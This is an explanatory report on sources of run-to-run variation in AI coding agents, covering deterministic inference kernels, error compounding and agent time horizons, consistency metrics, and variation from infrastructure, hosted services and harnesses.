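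These figures include changes of hardware, so they probably overstate the variation on a single server. FP32 results still depend on the order of operations, but the errors are so small that they rarely change which token is chosen. FP32 also takes about twice the memory and running time. A compromise that Yuan and colleagues call LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed.

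### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

In some mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can change which experts process a user's tokens, as well as how results are rounded. Each expert takes a limited number of tokens from the whole batch. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which goes through the tokens in order and assigns each to its top-ranked expert if there is still room. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes the same kind of limit. If someone else's request fills an expert first, a token in the user's request goes to a different expert or to none, which changes the calculation itself.

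Developers seldom publish how they serve their coding models, so it is unclear how many current ones have such limits. In the Feynman experiment, new kernels alone made a mixture-of-experts model repeatable, so the problem isn't universal.

Routers can also amplify rounding errors, since a near-tie between two experts can flip just as one between two tokens can. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that recomputes a model's tokens in a fixed order and discards everything from the first mismatch to the end of the block. It discarded 24 percent of the tokens from Qwen3-32B, which has no experts, and 45 percent from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. They suggest router flips as a plausible reason for the difference, though comparing two models can't establish it.

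### Making the kernels batch-invariant

Operations that treat each number separately don't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines identifies three that add numbers up and therefore need new kernels.

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires summing their squares. Each core handles whole tokens in a large batch, but in a small batch a fast kernel would split a single token's sum across the idle cores, which changes the order in which the squares are added. The batch-invariant version uses the same method for every batch size, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

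Matrix multiplication has the same problem with small batches. GPUs also have different instructions for blocks of different sizes, and each may add numbers in a different order. The simplest solution is to use one configuration for everything. Thinking Machines found this about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's standard library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kernels on matrices from Llama 3.1 8B and found a peak speed 63 percent lower.

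Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is the hardest of the three to make batch-invariant because its sums run over the whole context. Kernels usually split a long context into equal pieces, choosing the number of pieces that will keep the GPU busy. A context of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 in one batch and a different number of pieces in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, giving three of 256 and one of 232 every time. The result must also be the same whether the server processes a prompt all at once, processes it in chunks, or reuses stored results from an earlier request. Coding agents depend on this reuse because each tool call adds a little to a long context that the server has already processed.

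The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes built on these ideas. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, operators turn on vLLM's mode with a single environment variable, and it works on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel hardware.

The modes don't yet work in every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores a server produced for the same text as the batch, the chunks and the reuse of stored results varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's mode matched bit for bit in all 784 comparisons. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM and SGLang had mismatches in every type of test, and vLLM's scores matched in none of the 90 comparisons of different chunk sizes. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, but an operator who needs identical runs has to test the exact model and settings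 in use.

Qin and colleagues also built their own server and used formal verification tools to prove that its scores depend only on the request, given some assumptions about the compiler and hardware. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. So far it runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

### What repeatability costs

Deterministic modes slow a server down because its kernels can no longer adapt to the load. Measurements of the loss vary widely:

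| Method | Measured by | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant vLLM, 2025 prototype | Thinking Machines | 1,000 short answers, Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | Eight workloads, Llama 3.1 8B | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues | Six workloads, three large models | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

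Much of this loss may be avoidable with further engineering. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead for DeepSeek's own model. Its attention uses one kernel for full loads and another for light loads, and Qin and colleagues note that both add numbers in the same order.

Zhao and colleagues instead keep the fast standard kernels, most of which give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the batch size is fixed. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests while the model generates output. It produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With few real requests, however, most of the computation goes to dummies, so CoRun suits large benchmark runs better than a single programmer's agent.

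### Decode, verify and roll back

LLM-42, the system from Gond and colleagues, checks tokens after the server generates them and corrects any mistakes. The server first generates a block of tokens, for example 64, with its usual fast kernels. It then processes the whole block again in a single pass that always has the same shape, and so adds in the same order. If the two versions agree, the user receives the tokens. If they differ, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored internal values with those from the check, so that hidden differences can't affect later tokens.

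Checking tokens is much faster than generating them because the model can process known tokens in parallel. Each check also yields at least one final token, so the process can't get stuck. In tests on eight workloads where every request had to be repeatable, the server redid 11 percent of tokens on one workload and under 2.5 percent on the other seven.

LLM-42's main advantage is that it slows only the requests that need repeatability. When one request out of 11 needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary server's 931. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests and produced 415 tokens per second.

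The evidence on LLM-42's speed is mixed when every request has to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of their eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues, testing with 256 simultaneous requests, found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's deterministic mode. The LLM-42 prototype also can't reuse stored results from one turn to the next, so with a coding agent it would have to reprocess the entire context after every tool call.

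Chu and colleagues check only the tokens where the top two scores are close. For two models, checking 15 to 19 percent of tokens was enough to restore identical output, and this roughly halved the delay that LLM-42 adds. A reasoning model had so many near-ties that half of its tokens needed checking.

### Hosted services

Most users of the strongest coding agents can't turn any of this on, because the provider has to do it on its own servers. As of December 2026, no major hosted service appears to guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI and Microsoft offer seed settings only on a best-effort basis.

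Cost is a likely reason, because with a batch-invariant mode, one customer who wants repeatable output slows down everyone in the same batch. LLM-42 has a switch for individual requests, which would make repeatable output cheaper to sell.

### What a repeatable run is good for

Even on an operator's own machine, results are repeatable only while the whole setup stays the same. Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatability for CoRun only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs sharing the model are unchanged. Changing the number format alone is enough to break repeatability. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a correction that brings outputs in different formats closer together but doesn't make them identical. A team that upgrades its GPUs or serving software may therefore find that its agent solves a somewhat different set of tasks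 with the same model.

Making output repeatable also doesn't make it better. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. In the Feynman experiment, the new kernels produced the same one of the possible texts every time, but nothing in the method favors an accurate text. A coding agent would likewise repeat one of its possible runs, which may have failed.

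Reproducible runs help with debugging and with finding out what happened. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines replays in which an investigator alters one step of an agent's run to see whether that step caused the outcome. It concludes that how faithful such a replay can be depends on batch invariance rather than on control of the seed. The tools and files must also respond as they did in the original run.

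Consistent rounding also helps model developers in reinforcement learning, where one program generates attempts and another computes how to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. In a test by Thinking Machines, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. When the researchers made the two programs' results identical to the last bit, training ran smoothly without the correction.

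## How small differences grow over a long trajectory

In a coding agent, a single changed token can alter a command, and the command's output influences everything the model writes afterwards.

Hydari and Iqbal write the agent loop as a cycle. In round $r$, the agent's state $S_r$ (the goal, history, tools and environment) leads to a model text $Y_r$, an action $A_r$, an observation $O_r$ and then the next state:

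$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}.$$

A difference between two runs can disappear within a round, because different texts can contain the same command and different commands can return the same information. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated identical requests to tool-calling agents and found that the texts matched exactly less than 5 percent of the time, even among runs that called the same tools in the same order. But once two commands return different output, the runs work from different evidence. For example, one agent may have read a file that the other never opened. The runs can then diverge further without any more randomness, since even a deterministic model would respond differently to the two contexts.

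### Where two runs first differ

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the first token that differed after the shared prompt. The table gives the medians for their minimal harness, nano-agent.

| Model | Temperature | First different token | Position in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 1.0 | 5 | 0.1% |
| DeepSWE | 0 | 56 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 9 | 0.1% |
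| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 32 | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 115 | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 212 | 0.9% |

These percentages come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 0.5 percent for DeepSWE at temperature 1, but the chart shows that value at temperature 0.

Greedy decoding delayed the first difference by only 23 to 97 tokens in a run of thousands. At temperature 0, batch effects on the server are a likely source of these differences. If every token has the same chance of differing, a median first difference at token 56 implies a 1.2 percent chance per token, and a median at token 212 implies 0.3 percent. Chu and colleagues measured similar rates, 0.3 to 1.3 percent, when they changed only the batch. Qwen3-32B's median of 32 implies a somewhat higher rate of 2.1 percent.

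If each token has a small chance of differing between runs, the first difference appears after about the same number of tokens whether the runs are short or long. That point is a smaller percentage of a longer run, so an early first difference doesn't show that differences grow. Whether they grow depends on what the agent does after the first difference.

Bjarnason and colleagues illustrate this with django-9296, a SWE-bench Verified task from the web framework Django. Django's `Paginator` class splits a long list into pages, and the issue asks for an `__iter__` method so programmers can loop over the pages directly. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, including the plan to find the class first. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" for the class, and the other with "Let me check" Django's source code.

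The run that began with "search" assumed the file's location and searched only `django/core/paginator.py`. It had the right file, but it inserted the new method where it broke Python's syntax, and failed. The run that began with "check" searched the whole `django/core/` directory, examined the code's structure more carefully, put the method in the right place and passed.

One pair of runs can't show that the choice of search caused the failure. Both agents reached the right file, and the fatal mistake came later. The model might misplace the method just as often after the broader search. A researcher could test this by starting many new runs from each version of token 94 and comparing their success rates.

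Agents' actions also tend to diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* traces 60 percent of the differences in behavior to the first two steps. Agents' tool arguments were 28 percent less consistent with ambiguous task descriptions than with structured ones, and this effect was larger than that of the choice of model. When a bug report is vague, an agent has more room to start with a different search on each run.

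The two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used kept the full history in the context. Codex and many other production agents shorten, or compact, a long history, and the researchers left the effect of this to future work. Compaction could add a difference between runs if one run's summary omits an important file that another's includes, or it could remove some of the accumulated differences if both summaries keep the same few facts.

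### Whether errors compound

A simple model shows why long tasks are hard. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $q$, and one bad step ruins the run. The run then succeeds with probability $q^n$. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, a 30-step run succeeds 55 percent of the time and a 100-step run succeeds 13 percent of the time. To finish 90 percent of its 30-step runs, an agent would have to get 99.65 percent of its steps right.

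The model assumes that steps are independent, that all of them matter, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Coding agents often repair mistakes, for example after a test fails. If an agent with a 2 percent error rate fixes half of its errors, its success rate over 30 steps rises from 55 to 74 percent, and if it fixes 90 percent of them, to 94 percent. An error can also make later errors more likely, because the mistaken text remains in the context and the agent continues from it. Researchers call this self-conditioning.

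A success rate alone can't confirm the model either. An agent that misreads the task in 45 percent of runs and otherwise works perfectly also succeeds 55 percent of the time. More accurate steps wouldn't help that agent, but a clearer task description might help a great deal.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent at temperature 0.5. GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average and solved the task in 44 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 53.3 steps and solved it in 65 percent. If both models had the same error rate per step, Claude should have done much worse. Claude may simply make fewer errors, but steps also differ in kind. Running a test or rereading a function makes failure less likely, whereas a fixed error rate per step would make it another chance to fail.

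### Half-lives and time horizons

The best-known use of a compounding model concerns the time horizons published by METR, a research nonprofit. METR's current set has 228 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines an AI model's time horizon as the length, in human working time, of tasks that it solves with 50 percent probability. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. METR added each major new model to its chart of time horizons until May 2026, ending with Claude Mythos.

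The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with task length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. The version of the essay on Forethought's website gives the reasoning that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. Success then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope:

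$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $h$, the half-life, equals the time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would solve a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence for a constant hazard "merely suggestive".

By February 2026 he had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

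$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

The parameter $s$ sets the time scale. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower value means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what a $\kappa$ below 1 implies for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ |
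|---|---|---|
| Success on a 2-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |
| Longest task with 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The bottom rows are very uncertain. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long.

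Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind can't establish whether the hazard falls during a task, because they pool tasks of different difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard in both groups. Its overall success rate would fall from 100 to 47 percent as tasks lengthen to one hour, but only to 44 percent at two hours. The hazard appears to drop sharply, even though it is constant on every task, because the agent already fails nearly all of the hard tasks at one hour and lengthening the tasks further adds few failures.

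Repeated runs contain the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, one run succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ and two runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Under a constant hazard, pass^2 at one hour should therefore equal pass^1 at two hours, even if $\lambda$ varies between tasks. More generally, Zhao's model gives

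$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2(t) = \text{pass}^{\wedge}1\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right),$$

where $k$ describes the hazard within a task. If the hazard falls during a task, $k$ is below 1 and the equivalent single-run task is more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no model whose data showed a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, comparisons of runs launched at different times suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. It suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

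In a separate analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that the tasks agents have a 50% chance of passing in all of four runs are 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the tasks they have a 50% chance of passing in a single run. If the hazard were constant, they would be four times shorter. An agent with a one-hour horizon could therefore pass four runs in a row half the time on tasks of about 25 minutes, compared with 15 minutes under a constant hazard.

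Runs of the same task evidently agree more often than the constant-hazard model predicts. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, when about 60 percent would be expected if the runs were independent. This agreement could arise even if agents don't become more error-prone as they work. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, pass^2 would equal pass^1, and Zhao's method would indicate an extremely steep rise in hazard. Zhao points out that the difficulty of tasks for an agent may also grow faster than the time they take a person.

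Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also used an expert's estimate of human time for 29 percent of the tasks because it lacked valid measurements. Finding out how the hazard changes within a run would require a different experiment. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors to measure how often agents recover and how often one error leads to another.

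### Measuring how two paths differ

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's path in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The frequency score compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. It turns each run into a list of proportions, such as 40 percent searches and 20 percent edits. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two such lists. The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical and reaches its maximum when the runs share no type of action.

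The order score uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other:

$$\text{order score} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}.$$

Suppose one run goes search, open, edit, test, and another goes open, search, edit, test. Their frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, so their order score is 0.5.

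Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. For each, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean to get the coefficient of variation. They then average the coefficients and compute $e^{-\text{average}}$. If costs and times typically vary by 30 percent of their mean, the score is 0.74.

Agents scored much higher on frequency than on order, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign of weak planning, but part of the gap comes from how the scores are defined. Runs with the same sequence must also have the same frequencies, but the reverse isn't true, and under these formulas the order score can never exceed the frequency score. Comparing real runs with randomly shuffled ones would show how much of the gap reflects the agents' behavior.

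Neither measure accounts for whether a difference matters. Opening two files in the opposite order lowers the order score as much as editing before reading does. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to differences near the end of a run. It argues that variation at the start is often normal exploration, while variation that persists to the end suggests unreliable work. This weighting is reasonable for diagnosing an agent, but if Bjarnason and colleagues are right about the Django example, a difference in the first command can be the one that matters.

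### Longer runs and less predictable results

Bjarnason and colleagues write that longer trajectories amplify variance, but they did not compare variance between short and long runs. Their statement combines the claim that longer runs differ more in their paths with the claim that they differ more in their outcomes, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

The table below uses the simple compounding model to show why. It assumes that each step has a 98 percent chance of succeeding and that two runs that have matched so far have a 5 percent chance of choosing different commands at the next step.

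| Steps | Success rate | Two runs use the same commands throughout | Two runs have different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 17% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 30% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 50% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 200 | 2% | under 0.01% | 3% |

As runs get longer, their paths become steadily less alike. Their outcomes are least predictable at around 30 steps, then become more predictable because the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, shrinks as failure becomes almost certain. Two runs of 200 steps almost never take the same path, but both nearly always fail.

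The evidence on paths is consistent with the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs. Questions that took more steps produced more distinct sequences of actions, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across all models. This correlation is only weak evidence of cause, since hard questions may lead to both long and varied searches.

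Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. Its three levels of difficulty correspond roughly to length, from one or two steps at the easiest to six or more at the hardest. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily from easy to hard, depending on the model. It did not usually dip at the middle level, as one might expect because success rates there are closest to one half. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some models became more consistent on hard questions because they failed them every time.

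Under the formula, consistency can fall or rise steadily as questions get harder. It falls steadily for a model whose success rate drops from 90 percent on easy questions to 50 percent on hard ones, and rises steadily for a model whose success rate drops from 50 percent to 10. Consistency should dip at the middle level only for a model whose success rate goes from high to low across the three levels.

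As with paths, costs became less predictable for most models as questions got harder. Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on hard questions, so users can face large and variable bills even when the models predictably fail.

### Varied paths and wrong answers

In Mehta's HotpotQA study, an agent that took many different paths on a question was more likely to get it wrong. The last two columns compare questions where a model used at most two distinct action sequences with questions where it used at least four.

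| Model | Accuracy | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Accuracy, two or fewer | Accuracy, four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Difficulty explains much of this gap, because a hard question can cause both varied searches and wrong answers. Mehta calls it the main confounder and tries to control for it by grouping questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrinks to 7–17 points for three models and disappears for Claude. Treating difficulty as a continuous variable leaves a strong association for Gemini (a partial correlation of −0.49), a weak one for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and none for Claude. The measure of difficulty is imperfect because it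 includes each model's own answers.

On the 36 hardest questions, the relationship reversed for three of the four models. Models were consistent on one of these questions in 61 cases, and in 52 of them the grader marked the model's usual answer wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the official answer, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient grader, consistent runs again did better. But most of the 52 were real errors, where the model repeatedly reached the same wrong answer.

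Early divergence between runs was a poor predictor of wrong answers. Llama's runs diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5. But when Mehta used agreement at the second step to predict which questions a model would get wrong, the predictions were no better than chance for Llama and GPT-5 and slightly better for Claude and Gemini.

Answering a HotpotQA question took only four or five steps on average. The SWE-bench runs in Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* are closer to ordinary coding work, and they show a much weaker link between variation in an agent's work and failure. The last column counts the tasks on which a model submitted a patch in all five runs but none passed. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure.

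| Model | Average steps | Variation in steps | Similarity of patches | Runs solved | Silent failures, of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 18% | 0.13 | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 45% | 0.42 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 30% | 0.29 | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 58% | 0.31 | 18% | 33 |

*Variation in steps is the coefficient of variation across runs. Patch similarity is higher when a model's patches for a task are more alike.*

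Claude's number of steps varied the least between runs, but its patches were the least similar, and it solved the most tasks. Mehta's text describes its patches as the most consistent, which contradicts the published similarity scores. Across all pairings of model and task, variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to variation in the commands or the patches. An agent can therefore look consistent by one measure but not by another, and four models are too few to show which measure correlates with success.

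Many failures were repeated misreadings of the task. In astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, adding a certain kind of array to a table silently converts it to another type. The correct fix removes the four lines that do the conversion. Claude instead kept them and added a warning that the behavior would change in future. It spent 30 to 50 steps in each of five runs, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps and also failed every time. Claude's longer runs gave it more chances to take a different path, but it still misread the task each time.

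Another task, matplotlib-25311, shows that the length of a run can matter little to its outcome. Claude and GPT-5 both solved it in all five runs, Claude in an average of 74 steps and GPT-5 in an average of 10. In each run, Gemini kept repeating the same search and read commands until it reached the 250-step limit.

Mehta argues that misreadings like the one in Astropy are typical of silent failures, because a model's failed patches for a task resemble one another far more than they resemble patches for other tasks. This is weak evidence, since any two patches for the same bug are likely to change the same code. GPT-5's patches had a similarity of 0.27 on its silent failures and 0.29 across all tasks, and Llama's had 0.26 and 0.31. If the silent-failure and all-task figures use the same measure, the wrong patches were no more alike than patches in general.

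Some silent failures may come from faulty tests rather than misreadings. Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct fixes. Five runs are also too few to show that an agent can never solve a task, because an agent with a 20 percent success rate on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

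GPT-5 must have had mixed results on at least 11 of the 50 tasks. It solved 31 tasks at least once in five runs. If it had solved those 31 every time, it would have had 155 successful runs, but the published total is 111. These figures don't support Mehta's claim that on almost every task, either all five runs passed or none did.

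## Variation from the environment, the harness and the grader

Two runs can end differently even if the model writes the same commands in both. The commands run on a machine that may be short of memory, through a harness that may stop early, and a test suite grades the result. If these parts differ between two set-ups but stay the same from run to run, they can shift the average score without making either set-up less consistent.

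### Memory limits and time limits

Coding agents usually work in containers, each with a set amount of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, on its own cluster, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

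The cause was how the cluster enforced memory limits. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated short spikes.

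Anthropic then tried six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It published these figures for three of them:

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources prevented most of the errors but hardly changed the score, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit added almost 4 points to the score while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so most of that gain came from agents doing things that tight limits had ruled out. In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python data science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models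 do the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

The 6-point gap is a constant difference between set-ups, so an evaluator who always used strict limits could rerun the benchmark many times without discovering it. It would add to run-to-run variation only if the reruns used different set-ups. With 89 tasks and a disagreement rate of 20 percent, the run-to-run standard deviation should be about 3.4 points. Splitting the reruns evenly between the strictest and most generous settings would raise it to about 4.5 points. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

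Anthropic's figures don't show how far memory limits increase inconsistency within one set-up. At the 5.8 percent error rate, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 62 percent if the errors affected tasks at random in each run, and 94 percent if the same tasks ran out of memory every time.

Limits can turn harmless variation in time or memory use into different outcomes. Suppose an agent always solves a task if it has enough time, and its runs take 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If run times follow a normal distribution, the time limit has these effects:

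| Time limit | Runs that finish | pass^8 | Two runs have different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 98% | 83% | 4% |
| 50 minutes | 84% | 25% | 27% |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 16% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| 20 minutes | 2% | under 0.1% | 4% |

A time limit reduces consistency most when it is close to the usual length of a run. A slow model server can push runs past the limit. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but it hasn't measured this effect. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time.

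Agents cope better with errors they can see, such as a failed command they can retry, than with the system killing their container, which they can't recover from. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 20 percent, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy.

Online resources can also change between runs. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, including nine that relied on external packages or services that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight others had such limited resources that at least one valid solution could not finish consistently. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved the most from the fixes, by 12.1 percent.

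### Changes behind a model name

A hosted model service can change between runs in two ways. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) defines version drift as a change to the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings while the model stays the same, and product drift as the provider replacing or removing the model. Version drift is harder to detect. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that methods for telling models apart typically miss changes in how a provider serves the same model.

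*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes by requesting a single token and its probability. In hourly requests to 189 hosted endpoints over more than four months, shifts in the probabilities pointed to 37 changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Only about one endpoint in seven changed over the whole period, so such a change is unlikely during a one-day experiment. The risk is greater when researchers compare new results with scores from months earlier.

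Requests to the same model can go to differently configured servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers configured for a longer context, which gave worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8 percent of requests, but a routine change in load balancing raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour.

Even a rate of 0.8 percent matters for agents, because each run makes many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, 55 percent of runs with 100 requests would include at least one bad response. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so the bad responses were concentrated in fewer runs, but those runs were more badly affected. A separate compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable token, but only at certain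 batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

For open-weight models, the choice of provider also causes variation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model tested. Some causes were constant. For example, several providers cut answers off at a lower length than they advertised, and one never received the reasoning-effort setting, so its results were the same at all three levels. Other causes, such as rate limits and timeouts, can vary with server load.

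Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It normally makes sure no errors remain in its published benchmark scores, so this comparison shows larger differences than a careful evaluation would. Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which suggests that errors are most common when a model is new and evaluators are most eager to test it.

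Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a report on a hosted model should identify the provider and the time of measurement as well as the model. Their data cover speed, price, context length and error handling, but don't show how much answer quality varies.

### How the harness affects consistency

A harness can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's products, including Claude Code. None of the changes affected the underlying API.

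On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so a user who ran the same task on March 3 and March 5 could get different behavior without changing any settings. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the harness discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive as a result. On April 16, it added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 percent. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like random inconsistency. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

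Choosing a different harness can have a larger effect. According to Epoch AI, switching harnesses changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those are differences in average scores, but the results from Bjarnason and colleagues for Devstral-2 at temperature 0 show that consistency can change as well:

| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
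| pass@5 | 76.8% | 60.3% |
| pass@1 | 63.8% | 35.4% |
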